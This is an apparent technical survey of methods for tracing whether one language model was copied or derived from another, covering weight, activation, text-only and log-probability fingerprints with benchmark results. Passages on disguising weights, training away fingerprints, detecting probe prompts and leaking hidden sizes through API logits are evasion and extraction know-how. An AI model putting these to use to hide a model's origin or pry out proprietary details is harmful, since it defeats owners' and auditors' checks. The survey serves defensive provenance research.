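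A fingerprint that ignores more kinds of change has less information for telling models apart. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches space but not in which directions, so unrelated matrices can have similar singular values. In GhostSpec's own comparisons, Meta's Llama-2-13B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.78, although neither is known to derive from the other. OPT-6.7B scored 0.5025 against Llama-2-7B.

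### Undoing the disguise before comparing

The first step of AWM (Accurate Weight-Matrix Fingerprint, ICLR 2026) is meant to undo part of the disguise. It starts with the word embeddings, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension. The investigator keeps only the tokens both models share, so that the rows correspond, then computes the cosine similarity between every column of one table and every column of the other.

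The investigator must then pair each of the source's columns with exactly one of the suspect's so that the total similarity is as high as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, which a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm solves. Suppose the source's first column has cosines of 0.05 and −0.98 with the suspect's two columns, and the source's second has 0.97 and 0.03. Ignoring signs, pairing the columns in order gives a total of 0.08, and pairing them crosswise gives 1.95. The copyist must have swapped the columns, and the minus sign shows that the copyist also reversed the sign of one. Zeng and colleagues found that the method needs only about 100 shared tokens to work.

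The investigator applies this matching to the query and key matrices and compares them layer by layer with CKA, the measure that REEF uses for activations. CKA requires the rows of two tables to correspond, which the matching ensures. Rotating the columns, as attention allows, doesn't change the CKA score. The overall score is the average over all layers. When one model has fewer layers, the investigator pairs the layers by solving a second assignment problem. The whole comparison takes under 30 seconds on one NVIDIA 3090, a consumer graphics card.

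AWM uses a corrected form of CKA. When a Gram matrix is built from few rows with many dimensions, its largest entries are usually on the diagonal, which compares each row with itself. This can make two unrelated models look alike, because both have large diagonals. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, ordinary CKA can reach 0.976 for unrelated representations with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. REEF also uses 200 samples, but the bias is smaller when activations vary mainly along a few dimensions, as real ones often do. The corrected version leaves out the diagonal and adjusts for what remains. In AWM, the gap between fine-tuned and unrelated models was 356 standard deviations with the corrected version and 18 with ordinary CKA.

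Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 pairs of a base model and a known derivative, with ten pairs for each of six kinds of modification. Some derivatives had been trained on up to 5.5 trillion further tokens. Others were made by upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, a larger model that uses only some of its parts for each token. The table shows the share of derivatives that each method detected at a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent.

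| Modification | AWM | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Continued pretraining | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Added image, audio or video input | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pruning | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Upcycling | 100% | 90% | 0% |

The AUC was 1.000 for AWM, 0.957 for HuRef and 0.778 for REEF. To test unrelated models, Zeng and colleagues took ten independently trained models with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion, and compared every pair within each group, 90 pairs in all. On a scale of 0 to 100, AWM averaged 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.26 for the larger ones, and no pair scored above 1.5. REEF averaged 42 and 47. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, REEF gave scores of 92 to 96 to every pairing of Llama, Llama 2 and two versions of OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Llama.

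REEF did far better in other teams' tests, described earlier, so part of the gap may come from the choice of models or the way Zeng and colleagues ran REEF. They had an interest in their own method doing better. The comparison with HuRef is fairer in that respect, because three of AWM's five authors also worked on HuRef.

The absence of false positives is also limited evidence. Even if the 90 comparisons had been independent, the true false-positive rate could be about 3 per cent, and they were not independent because they drew on only 20 models. A perfect AUC does not provide a threshold either. The published results imply that a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, pruned from the 8-billion-parameter version, scored only about 4 out of 100. This was higher than every unrelated pair, but a cut-off of 50 would have missed this model and four other derivatives.

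All 60 derivatives came from ordinary development, so the perfect scores show that AWM works after further training and restructuring. The argument that it also resists disguise relies on the mathematical analysis.

### What evasion costs

A copied model can be rearranged without losing quality. *SELF* (2025) proposes another fingerprint based on singular values and eigenvalues. In one of its tests, reordering a model throughout changed the query and key weights substantially, but it changed the logits by only 0.00008, about what one would expect from rounding, and the fingerprint by 0.0049. *FNF* (2026) introduces another disguise, called "weight repackaging", and reports that its own fingerprint, which compares groups of units that are active together, still identified the model.

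To get past tests that ignore such rearrangements, a copyist has to change what the model computes. In the HuRef experiments, Zeng and colleagues continued training a model with an extra loss term that pushed its weights away from their original direction, which damaged the model. *Ghost in the Transformer* reports a similar attempt to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model so that its singular values changed but its performance on the task didn't. The paper says that doing both was difficult but gives no figures. The custom-loss attack on REEF also failed. In all three cases, the team that proposed the fingerprint also designed the attack, so it had little reason to attack as hard as a thief would. The results make it plausible that hiding a model's origin damages its quality, but they don't establish how much quality a well-funded copyist would lose.

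Very long training can hide a model's origin from some tests without ruining the model. After Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5.5 trillion more tokens to make Qwen2.5-Coder, HuRef could no longer distinguish the pair from unrelated models. AWM still gave the pair a score of about 38 out of 100. Training for this long makes little economic sense as a way to conceal a theft, because 5.5 trillion tokens is nearly three times what Meta used to pretrain Llama 2, and anyone who could afford that much training could train a model from scratch.

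Fingerprints that rely on a model's answers are easier to defeat. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes four common weaknesses and attacks that exploit them. One weakness is that prompts optimised to draw out a telltale reply look like strings of random tokens, so the operator of a suspect model can detect and block them without changing its weights. The paper also reports a 100 per cent success rate against ChainHash, a scheme that relies on planted questions and answers.

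### Which model came first

Like REEF's score, those of AWM, HuRef and GhostSpec are the same in both directions, so they can't show which of two models is the parent. Someone can exploit this by claiming to have made the parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a claimant who obtains a close relative of somebody else's model, such as its grandparent, and presents it as the direct parent to gain credit. In the paper's method, a trusted authority receives the two models and the weights from which the alleged parent's training began, which the claimant is assumed to be unable to forge.

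Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, instead bring in a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Let A, B and W stand for the weights of the two disputed models and the witness. The investigator subtracts A from each of the others and measures the cosine of the angle between the two differences:

overlap(A; B, W) = ⟨B − A, W − A⟩ / (‖B − A‖ · ‖W − A‖)

The investigator then does the same from B, and the model with the lower overlap is probably the parent. For example, if models had only two weights each, the parent might be at (0, 0) and its two fine-tuned children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the children are at right angles, so the overlap is 0. From the first child, the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to the other child is (−1, 1). The overlap is 0.71 because the way to the sibling leads partly back towards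 the parent.

The method depends on different fine-tuning runs moving the weights in nearly unrelated directions, which is usual when there are billions of weights. Li and colleagues show that the parent has the lower overlap exactly when ρ < λ/2, where ρ is the cosine between the child's update and the witness's, and λ is the length of the child's update divided by that of the witness's. A very lightly tuned child may not meet this condition. If its update is a tenth as long as the witness's and the cosine between them is 0.1, the overlap is 0.1 from the parent and 0 from the child, so the test wrongly identifies the child as the parent.

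Li and colleagues assembled 176 language models in 16 families. The method identified the parent in 95.3 per cent of decisions with one witness and in 99.4 per cent with all available witnesses. Naming the model with the smaller weights as the parent was right in 76.9 per cent. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from unverified model descriptions on Hugging Face.

Two companies may also have started independently from the same open-weight model, which would make their products siblings. Siblings should have high values for both overlaps, while a parent and child should have one low and one high. Telling the two kinds of pair apart proved harder, with an average accuracy of 82.4 per cent across them, and requires a threshold set on other model families.

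An investigator first has to establish that the models belong to one family and find a witness. The subtraction also works only if each position in the files holds the same weight in all three models, so it would fail if the suspect's weights had been reordered. Li and colleagues say they haven't validated the method against deliberate tampering. AWM's matching step could recover the order of the dimensions that all layers share. But someone copying a model can also shuffle the neurons inside each layer, and an investigator would have to match those separately before testing which model came first.

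## LeaFBench: the same models tested with and without inside access

Most results so far come from teams that tested their own methods on models they chose. LeaFBench, a benchmark Shao and colleagues released in 2025, runs eight methods on the same set of models. Four of the methods need the suspect model's weights, activations or gradients, and the other four need only the text it generates, so the results show how much inside access helps.

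### The models and the methods

Shao and colleagues started with seven foundation models of 1.1 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral-7B, Gemma 2, TinyLlama and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They assembled 149 model instances around these, including 65 separate downloads from Hugging Face. The downloads include the pretrained originals, various derivatives and the instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to answer requests instead of just continuing a text.

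The other 84 instances use the instruction-tuned models' weights unchanged and differ only in how the model runs. Some have a system prompt, such as one telling the model to play Elon Musk. Others have different sampling settings, or software that looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. In two set-ups for each model, the operator interferes with the test by having a small model reword every query or by adding random noise to the logits. Shao and colleagues count 13 techniques in all, but one of these categories is the unmodified pretrained models.

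Thirteen models serve as sources, six pretrained and seven instruction-tuned. Pairing each source with all 149 instances gives 1,937 pairs. Based on the published list of models, at most 279 of these pairs (about 14 per cent) are related.

Among the methods with inside access, HuRef compares combinations of weights that stay the same when the weights are rearranged, and REEF compares activations. PDF (Parameter Distribution Fingerprint) is simpler and resembles the first fingerprint example above. The investigator calculates the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer of both models, then correlates the two sets of values. The fourth method, Gradient, compares summary statistics of the two models' gradients.

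The text-only methods vary more. LLMmap uses a neural network to turn a model's answers to eight fixed questions into a vector. SEF (Sentence Embedding Fingerprinting), a simple baseline that Shao and colleagues built, averages such vectors over questions about ethics, biomedicine, reading comprehension and programming. For TRAP, the investigator uses the source's weights to search for a string of characters that makes the source give a chosen answer, then checks whether the string makes the suspect give the same answer.

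MET (Model Equality Testing) compares two sets of sampled completions with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two completions from the source, y and y′ are two from the suspect, k measures how far two completions agree position by position, and E is the average. Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and the source answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time and the suspect 50 per cent. Two answers from the source agree with probability 0.68, two from the suspect with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The result is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Two models with identical distributions would give 0, apart from sampling error.

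The table shows the overall results.

| Method | What the investigator compares | AUC | Derivatives detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | Gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| LLMmap | Text | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| MET | Text | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| SEF | Text | 0.581 | 28.2% |
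| TRAP | Text | 0.712 | 22.7% |

Every method with inside access did better than every method without it, but Gradient, which has inside access, beat MET, which does not, by less than two percentage points at the 1 per cent false positive rate. Access to the weights helps much less if the investigator measures the wrong property. The ranking also depends on the error rate an investigator can accept. TRAP has the best AUC of the text-only tests but the worst detection rate when false accusations must be rare.

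Most of this would not show up in accuracy, the share of all pairs that a method judges correctly. REEF and MET both had an accuracy of 0.892, although REEF caught nearly twice as many derivatives at the strict threshold. Because so few pairs are related, a test that labelled every pair unrelated would be right about 86 per cent of the time.

### Why the text-only tests did worse

Sampling makes a model's text partly random, and system prompts and fine-tuning can change its style. Output-only tests rely on this indirect, partly random behaviour, which Shao and colleagues give as the reason for the gap between these tests and those with inside access.

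The detailed results suggest that fine-tuning reduced MET's performance more than system prompts or sampling settings did. MET had an AUC of 0.725 when the suspect models were unaltered instruction-tuned models, 0.719 with role-playing prompts, 0.728 with altered sampling settings and 0.699 with retrieved documents. It fell further, to 0.659, with short general-purpose prompts such as one declaring the model "completely uncensored". On fine-tuned models, MET did no better than chance.

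| Change to the weights | HuRef AUC | REEF AUC | MET AUC | TRAP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.984 | 0.843 | 0.505 | 0.619 |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (such as LoRA) | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.509 | 0.661 |
| Quantisation | 1.000 | 0.851 | 0.589 | 0.743 |
| Merging | 0.985 | 0.936 | 0.568 | 0.670 |
| "Distillation" | 1.000 | 0.843 | 0.561 | 0.567 |

In these figures, the gap between tests with and without inside access remains among suspects whose weights changed, so exact copies in the benchmark don't fully explain it. HuRef and PDF read stored weights, which a system prompt doesn't change. For these two tests, 84 of the 149 instances are therefore exact copies of an instruction-tuned model, which raises their overall scores.

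The choice of source model also mattered a great deal. TRAP's AUC was between 0.776 and 0.889 when the source was an instruction-tuned model, but between 0.504 and 0.707 when it was a pretrained one. A pretrained model given a question may continue with more questions or change the subject, while its instruction-tuned descendant answers it, so the descendant's style can be closer to that of another company's assistant than to its parent's. LLMmap's AUC was only 0.257 with the pretrained Gemma 2 as the source, so it usually ranked unrelated models above Gemma's descendants. The better results for instruction-tuned sources should be read with some caution, because more than half of the related suspects in each family use exactly the same weights as the source.

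LeaFBench also used two of the text-only tests, MET and TRAP, to find derivatives, which neither was designed to do. MET is meant to check whether a service runs the model it advertises, so a fine-tuned copy should fail it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* makes a similar point about TRAP, whose prompts are meant to identify one exact model and fail on others. LeaFBench therefore shows that these tools are poor at finding derivatives, but it doesn't show that text carries no evidence of descent.

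### Why plain weight comparison beat representations

REEF uses the suspect model's activations, but it still missed more than a third of the derivatives at the strict threshold. Shao and colleagues suggest that this is because unrelated models can have similar activations even when their weights differ greatly. Both models in a pair process the same prompts, so they have to represent much of the same content. This can raise the scores of unrelated pairs until they overlap with those of true derivatives.

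This explanation fits the high REEF scores that the AWM team found among independently trained models, but it doesn't account for the large differences between families. REEF perfectly separated Mistral's descendants from all other models, but its AUC was only 0.750 for Llama-2-7B, the model on which REEF's inventors had reported almost complete separation. The weight comparisons were more consistent, with an AUC of 1.000 for 12 of the 13 sources. The exception was TinyLlama, where HuRef had 0.937 and PDF 0.877.

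PDF ranked first on LeaFBench, but the benchmark didn't test disguised weights. Its two kinds of interference change the model's input or output and leave the stored weights alone. Reordering the weights wouldn't affect PDF, because a standard deviation doesn't depend on order, but rescaling them could. If someone copies a model, then doubles every weight in one layer's query matrix and halves every weight in its key matrix, the dot products between queries and keys stay the same, but the query matrix's standard deviation doubles and the key matrix's halves. Using a different factor in each layer would distort the whole sequence of standard deviations. HuRef multiplies the two matrices together, which cancels the factors. An investigator who suspects deliberate concealment therefore has reason to prefer HuRef or AWM, even though PDF did slightly better here.

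### What the benchmark counts as distillation

LeaFBench lists all seven models in its "distillation" category, like the DeepSeek model mentioned earlier, under the model whose weights they inherited. Judging by its name, one was distilled from a DeepSeek R1 model based on Qwen-32B, but LeaFBench counts it as a descendant of Mistral-7B, the model it started from.

HuRef and PDF's AUC of 1.000 in this category therefore reflects inherited weights. LeaFBench has no pairs that would test whether a method can identify the teacher. The text-only methods' AUCs of 0.515 to 0.567 also measure how well they found the starting model, so they would be lower if a model's text had become more like its teacher's.

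### From error rates to accusations

In the earlier example of 1,000 suspects with 10 true derivatives, a false positive rate of 1 per cent led to about 10 wrong accusations. At that rate PDF catches 9.9 of the 10 derivatives on average, REEF 6.3 and MET 3.6. The share of accusations that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of derivatives among the suspects, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. For PDF this gives 0.00992 / (0.00992 + 0.0099), or about 50 per cent. For REEF it is 39 per cent and for MET 26 per cent. Even the most accurate test in the benchmark can't justify an accusation on its own if the investigator has simply screened every model on a website.

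If other evidence already points to one suspect, and the investigator initially puts the chance of derivation at one in two, a positive result raises it to 99 per cent with PDF and 97 per cent with MET. A negative result lowers it to about 1 per cent with PDF but only to 39 per cent with MET, because MET misses nearly two derivatives in three. A negative result from a text-only test of this quality therefore does little to rule out derivation.

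These percentages assume that the false positive rate really is 1 per cent. In LeaFBench, that means about 17 unrelated pairs wrongly matched, all drawn from seven model families. A suspect from another family, perhaps trained on much the same data as the source, could have a higher chance of a false match.

### Newer tests that use only text

Several teams have since reported much better results from text. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses unrelated models as controls, because even unrelated models sometimes agree. The test sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect, the alleged parent and the controls, and records only the most likely next token from each. The similarity between two models is the share of prompts on which their tokens match. The suspect counts as a derivative only if it matches the alleged parent significantly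 more often than it matches any of the controls.

Suppose the suspect matches the alleged parent on 420 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 350. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 7-point gap is 3.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. Nikolić and colleagues use a stricter threshold for some of the comparisons, because a large gap is more likely to appear by chance when there are many controls.

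The experiments used two collections containing over 600 models in total, none larger than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the identified parents were correct, and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives. About 500 prompts gave similar results when they were chosen because the known models disagreed on them. Using more prompts helped the test find more derivatives, but it also made small resemblances between unrelated models statistically significant, so a larger share of the identified parents was wrong.

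The controls were essential. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four, chosen at random, the share of correct identifications fell to 55 per cent in one collection and below 10 per cent in the other. The second collection included specialised models, and a medical model may resemble another medical model more than it resembles four general ones. In that collection, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives, so the high share of correct accusations wouldn't carry over to a search where derivatives are rare. The method also assumes that the suspect's maker isn't trying to evade it.

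*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* introduces LLMPrint, which uses prompts built for one particular source. Prompt injection normally means slipping text into a model's input to override its instructions. Here the investigator uses the same optimisation technique to find endings for the request "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". Each ending should make the source slightly prefer one word of a chosen pair to the other. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the two words, the search minimises

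L = −log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻|

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and α sets the balance between the terms. The first term rewards a preference for the first word and the second keeps the preference small. A further term keeps other words from crowding out the pair. With logits of 5.1 and 5.0, for instance, the source would choose the first word in 52.5 per cent of the cases in which it chose either. An unrelated model has no particular reason to share such a narrow preference. A fine-tuned descendant may lose some of these preferences but should keep more of them than chance would explain.

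The investigator repeats this for about 300 pairs, counts how often the suspect prefers the same word as the source, and uses unrelated models to set the threshold. If only text is available, estimating the preference takes about 100 requests per prompt, or about 30,000 per suspect. Building the prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 60 hours on one graphics card.

The researchers tested five source models against 463 models with further training and 230 quantised ones. Using only text, LLMPrint detected 87 to 96 per cent of the further-trained derivatives and 81 to 98 per cent of the quantised ones, depending on the source. Its false positive rate never exceeded 1.5 per cent, but the unrelated models all descended from the other sources in the test, so that rate was measured on few model families. In the same test, with Llama-3-8B as the source, TRAP detected 60 per cent of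 the further-trained derivatives but also flagged half of the unrelated models. A copyist who knew LLMPrint's prompts and word pairs could completely train away the preferences it checks for, but one who knew only the general method mostly failed.

ZeroPrint, the method that Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, propose, measures how answers change when the question changes slightly. The investigator takes two code-completion prompts and makes four variants of each by replacing words with close synonyms. Sending all ten prompts 20 times each uses 200 requests. An embedding model then turns prompts and answers into vectors, and the investigator looks for a matrix J such that

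Δy ≈ J Δx

where Δx is the change in the prompt's vector and Δy the change in the average answer's vector. J estimates the model's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output dimension responds to each input dimension. The investigator averages J over the two prompts and correlates the source's matrix with the suspect's.

The argument for this approach is that rates of change reveal more about a model's weights than outputs do. Shao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that for a single artificial neuron with one weight, the rate of change carries more than four times as much information about the weight as the output does. But a language model has billions of weights, and the estimate of J is very rough because, with vectors of 768 numbers, the investigator fits J's 589,824 entries to four observed changes per prompt.

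ZeroPrint is the only one of these newer methods with results on LeaFBench, and its advantage there is small. It had an AUC of 0.720, against 0.712 for TRAP, a difference within the variation between runs. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, it detected 36.6 per cent of the derivatives, while MET detected 32.9 per cent in the same experiment. Sending more requests, with 14 variants per prompt instead of four, raised ZeroPrint's AUC to 0.778. When Shao and colleagues took one answer per prompt instead of averaging 20, the AUC dropped to 0.607, which shows how much sampling noise can reduce the accuracy of a test of this kind.

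In August 2026 a team from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Alibaba and Microsoft reported a much higher figure in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*. Their test uses multiple-choice questions, so only the letter of the answer counts. For each question, the investigator picks an answer that the source would almost never give, then uses the source's weights to find text that, when added to the question, makes the source give that answer. If the suspect gives the same unlikely answers to enough of the altered questions, the test classifies it as a derivative.

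To decide which questions to keep, the investigator compares the target answer's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), with and without the added text. Suppose the source chooses B with a probability of 2 per cent without the text and 95 per cent with it. The log-odds are then −3.9 and 2.9, and the question's margin is the smaller distance from zero, 2.9. A larger margin means a stronger signal in the source, but strong additions may also sway unrelated models. The team's guarantee of a gap between derivatives and unrelated models depends on assumed limits on how much of the effect derivatives lose and how much unrelated models pick up.

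The method had an average AUC of 0.986 across four model families, which is not comparable with HuRef's similar score on LeaFBench. ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.913 in the same experiment, far above its 0.720 on LeaFBench, so either the suspects were easier to classify or the procedure differed in some other way that helped. The new method did beat ZeroPrint and TRAP under the experiment's own conditions. Nikolić and colleagues and the LLMPrint team also chose their own suspects, and nobody has yet shown that their results would hold on LeaFBench's mixture of fine-tuned models and altered services.

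Still, the newer results are good evidence that text can help trace derivatives. LLMPrint and the multiple-choice method were tested on many fine-tuned models, the kind of suspect on which the older methods failed. Both methods look for choices that the source model makes in response to carefully constructed prompts, and largely ignore style. Both also require full access to the source model. If the source is open-weight, anyone can construct such prompts and send them to a suspect service that returns only text.

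### Services that imitate another model

Matching text can also result from deception. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, found that a service could pass off a weaker model as a stronger one in text-based identity tests and charge the stronger model's price. Matching answers therefore don't prove that a service is running the expected model or a derivative of it, but an investigator who can read the weights has a way to check.

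## Log-probabilities: what partial access to an API reveals

Some services return the log-probability of each token along with the text. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kim and Lee examined how much an outside auditor can learn from these numbers without choosing the prompts or relying on a watermark. They evaluated 182 model variants in six families.

### One number per token

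To compare likelihoods, an investigator takes a reply from the suspect service, feeds it to the source model and records the log-probability the source model assigns to each token.

Suppose the service writes three tokens and reports log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, an average of −0.2. The source assigns the same tokens −0.2, −0.2 and −0.5, an average of −0.3, so the gap is 0.1. Another model from the family assigns them −0.9, −0.4 and −1.1, an average of −0.8, so the gap is 0.6. On this reply, the service's model is closer to the source than to the other model. Three tokens are very weak evidence, so an investigator would average the gap over many replies.

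If the service samples at a temperature of 1 and both models see the same prompt, the total gap per reply averages out to a standard measure of difference, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = E[log p(y) − log q(y)]

Here p(y) is the suspect's probability for a reply y, q(y) is the source's, and E is the average over the suspect's replies. The divergence is 0 only if p(y) = q(y) for every reply. Light fine-tuning usually changes these probabilities less than independent training does.

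Kim and Lee used a likelihood gap to separate a model's descendants from other members of its family, and reported AUCs of 0.85 to 1.00. The test needed only one log-probability per returned token. Without log-probabilities the signal disappeared, but an auditor who knew the prompts could still compare the texts themselves.

The same signal could not show which derivative a service was running or how models in a family descended from one another. It also failed against adversarial system prompts. A hidden instruction changes the probabilities of a reply, so a source model that scores the reply without that instruction can give different probabilities from an exact copy that received it. Kim and Lee therefore recommend the test for "triage", a first screening to decide which suspect models deserve closer study.

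### Reconstructing a family tree

An investigator who can choose the text that the models score can learn more. Ogawa and colleagues use this to reconstruct whole family trees, including which model is the parent in each pair. Fine-tuning on a set of examples makes those examples more probable, and a child model inherits the increase from its parent.

For a model m, an input x and a given answer y, they average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

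S_m(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σ_i log p_m(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and y_<i is the tokens before the i-th. The investigator computes S for examples of each task the models may have been trained on. The deviation δ(f → m) for a task is the average of S_m − S_f over its examples, so it is positive if m fits the task better than f does.

Suppose a developer fine-tuned an original model on mathematics, then fine-tuned the result on translation. The average log-probabilities might be:

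| Examples | Original | Mathematics model | Translation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −1.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Translation | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.0 |

From the mathematics model to the translation model, only the translation score rises, by 0.4. From the original to the translation model, both scores rise, which suggests an intermediate generation. In the reverse direction, from the translation model to the mathematics model, the translation score falls. Only a true parent should differ from its child by one clear increase and nothing else, so the method scores each possible parent f of m as

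s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest deviations and δ_min is the lowest. In the example, the mathematics model scores 0.4 as the parent of the translation model and the original scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The reverse link, from the translation model to the mathematics model, scores −0.4. An algorithm then picks the tree with the highest total score. This is TRACE-Edge. A simpler version, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks that each model seems to have learned and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter.

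Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models to test this. The original models were two Llama models and one Qwen model, each with 3 or 8 billion parameters, and they used LoRA for all the fine-tuning. The table gives the share of models for which each method identified the correct parent, first with examples from the training data and then with unseen examples of the same tasks.

| Method | Training examples | Unseen examples |
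|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |
| Comparing only the most likely token | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| Always naming the original model | 0.317 | 0.317 |

Log-probabilities help a good deal if the investigator has the training examples, as a company might after hiring a vendor to fine-tune a model. With unseen examples, TRACE-Edge's lead over the comparison of top tokens is small compared with its variation between trees (a standard deviation of 0.206). On the trees descended from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TRACE-Edge named the right parent in only 23.3 per cent of cases, and always naming the original model would have been right more often. By contrast, a comparison of the models' weights found every parent-child link in every tree, but not which model was the parent.

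The main test also assumes that the investigator knows the original model and every fine-tuning task, and has access to every model in the tree. These assumptions suit an audit with good records, but in a dispute over a closed service, the investigator may have neither the intermediate models nor a list of what the developer trained on.

### How answers shift when the question changes

Zeng and colleagues' method, BReF, measures how a model's answer probabilities change when a question is reworded. It ranked the documented parent first in all 22 cases in the comparison for which they re-ran REEF. BReF needs the probabilities of all four answer letters (A, B, C and D), so an API that returns only one log-probability per token isn't enough.

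The investigator puts 971 multiple-choice questions to each model, then asks each question again with each of 13 fixed edits, such as added noise, changed formatting or a partial rewrite. For each edit and each of the four answer letters, the investigator calculates the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If an edit raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers that of C from 0.3 to 0.2, the values are 0.18 and −0.41. Each question yields 13 × 4 = 52 such numbers.

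For each pair of models, the investigator keeps the 25 questions on which both react most strongly. The score is the cosine similarity between the two models' lists of reactions, rescaled from 0 to 1. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the reactions, so their size affects only which questions are kept.

Across the 34 models of the REEF re-run, the average score was 0.967 for a model and its direct parent, 0.787 for other pairs in the same family and 0.532 for pairs from different families. The AUC was 1.000 for separating direct parents from other families, but 0.897 for separating direct parents from other relatives, so a single cut-off would confuse some relatives with parents. The lower AUC is compatible with the perfect ranking because the ranking compares only the candidates for one suspect, while the AUC compares scores across all suspects.

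In the same experiment, the investigator found all 22 parents using the probabilities, but would have found 14 using only each model's top-ranked letter on the same questions and edits. This comparison is a fairly direct measure of what the probabilities add. The benefits of selecting the 25 questions and of looking at how the probabilities shifted are less clear. The investigator found 19 parents when using all 971 questions, and also 19 when comparing the probabilities without looking at their shifts. With only 22 cases, neither result differs significantly from 22 out of 22.

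Testing each model takes 14 × 971 = 13,594 requests. An investigator who can run the model can complete them in under seven minutes on one graphics card, but sending that many to a paid service would be conspicuous. Zeng and colleagues say that a high score alone does not prove lineage or ownership.

### What a full set of logits reveals

The complete list of a model's logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, can reveal something about the weights themselves. In the last step, the model multiplies its final vector of activations, h, by a matrix W:

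ℓ = Wh

The hidden size d is the number of entries in h, and v is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Typical values are 4,096 for d and 100,000 for v. The 100,000 logits therefore depend on only 4,096 numbers, and every logit vector the model can produce lies in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions.

In a model with three tokens and a hidden size of 1, let W be the column (3, −1, −2). If h is 2, the logits are (6, −2, −4). If h is −1, they are (−3, 1, 2). Every possible logit vector lies on one line in three-dimensional space. The vector (1, 2, −3) is not on that line, so it must come from another model, whatever the prompt was.

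A service that reports log-probabilities reveals nearly as much as one that reports logits. The softmax loses only the average of the logits, so an investigator can compare log-probabilities with logits by subtracting each set's average from its values. In the first section's example, the log-probabilities −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 become 1, 0 and −1, and so do the logits 2, 1 and 0.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the subspace as a signature. An investigator collects full outputs until new ones stop adding dimensions, then checks whether an output of unknown origin is a combination of those already collected. In their tests, an output of the small open-weight model Pythia-70M fitted the subspace of the version that produced it, but not the subspaces of the versions saved just before and after it in training.

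The number of dimensions also reveals the model's hidden size. Finlayson and colleagues used nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to estimate a size of 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count.

The method works even when the service doesn't return full outputs. OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users add a bias to any token's logit, which can push a rare token into the visible list. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.67. After the user adds 10 to a rare token's logit, the service returns 0.52 for the rare token and 0.32 for the top one. The bias has multiplied the ratio between them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Reversing this shows that the rare token's true probability is about 0.00005. With five visible tokens, a numerically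 stable version of the method takes about 25,000 requests per full output. The estimated price of mapping the whole subspace was 512 dollars, or 2,724 dollars if the service's answers varied at random.

A system prompt changes h but not W, so it can't move an output outside the subspace. The signature therefore handles system prompts better than the likelihood gap does, and a match is good evidence that two models share a final matrix. It is much weaker at finding derivatives, because fine-tuning can change W, so a mismatch doesn't rule out descent. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could evade the test with slight fine-tuning. The subspace survives if the developer fine-tunes only other layers.

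### Why REEF's measure needs more than logits

Full outputs might seem to make it possible to use REEF, which compares models' activations with linear CKA. The investigator can describe each output with d coordinates inside the subspace. These coordinates equal Ah, where h is the final representation and A is an unknown invertible matrix.

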